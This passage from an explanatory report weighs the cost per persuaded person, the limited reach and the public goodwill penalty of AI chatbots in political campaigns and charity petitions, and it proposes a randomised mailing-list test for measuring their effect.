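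With the median answer, an advertisement would persuade about one in 143 viewers, at a cost of about $7 per person persuaded. At these prices, a chatbot would cost at least $48 per person persuaded even with its full effect, and between $340 and $530 if its effect also shrank to 14% of its full size. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper, though it is better evidence of how the money is spent. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest went on finding people and paying them to talk, so cheaper models would hardly change the total.

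The number of available participants also limits reach. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield about 5,500 persuaded voters if all of them took part. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who gave a different answer about a policy, and nobody checked whether any of them voted differently.

### The penalty for using AI

People may also think less of a campaign that uses an AI chatbot to talk with them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign was trying to inform or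 persuade.

People judged the AI version more harshly on five of six measures in both countries. On seven-point scales, they rated it about 0.6 points less acceptable and the organisation behind it about half a point worse. They also said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future. The exception was their willingness to take part, which was equally low for a chatbot and a human.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that a campaign could get as many conversations as before while losing goodwill, and that counting participants would not reveal the loss. The loss occurs among everyone who learns about the chatbot, including the large majority who never talk with it. If 1% of people engage and the other 99% think slightly worse of the organisation, the campaign could lose more than it gains.

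This is uncertain because participants reacted to a description rather than a real chatbot, and they reported only what they intended to avoid. All the campaigns also came from the opposing side. A supporter of Save the Children might be less bothered by a chatbot from a charity she already trusts. But the penalty also applied to campaigns meant only to inform. In Britain, using AI lowered some ratings more for these campaigns than for persuasive ones, probably because people had a better opinion of that kind of contact to begin with.

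### Reaching people who already agree

Most of this evidence is about changing the minds of strangers or opponents. A charity that wants signatures has an easier task, because the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the petition, and the charity may have their email addresses.

Suppose a charity emails 50,000 past donors and 10% of them talk with its chatbot. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 20 percentage points, the charity gains 1,000 signatures. At the engagement rate on Meta, it would have to reach about 570,000 strangers to gain as many, even if the conversations had the same effect on them. The 10% is invented, but the example shows why poor reach may be less of a barrier to mobilisation than to persuasion.

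The researchers who ran the eight-week experiment expect people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be unusually engaged and to hold firm opinions. Firm opinions make these people hard to persuade, but may also make them easier to mobilise for causes they already support. However, they may already sign petitions, donate and vote without encouragement.

These conversations are a small share of the total. In an Anthropic analysis that the same researchers cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting. About 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even these small shares amount to many conversations.

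### What campaigns have deployed

Campaigns can raise the subject with voters themselves. They already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some now reportedly use AI to reply to voters who answer, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Their sources include a July 2026 report by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election by the firm Convos. They also cite evidence that covert influence operations have used AI in the same way.

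Such reports show what campaigns have tried, but they are poor evidence that those methods worked. Voters who reply to a text message are more interested in politics than those who ignore it, so they would probably be more likely to vote even if the AI's replies had no effect. A firm that sells the service also has a reason to publicise campaigns that won.

A campaign or charity could measure a chatbot's reach, engagement and persuasion together by randomly choosing which half of its mailing list gets a link to the chatbot, then comparing signatures between the halves and counting everyone it emailed, including people who never clicked. If 5% of people would sign anyway, 2% talk with the chatbot and each conversation raises the chance of signing by 20 percentage points, the overall difference is 0.4 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 47,000 people in each half, which is far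 more than took part in either petition experiment, but a large charity could email that many.
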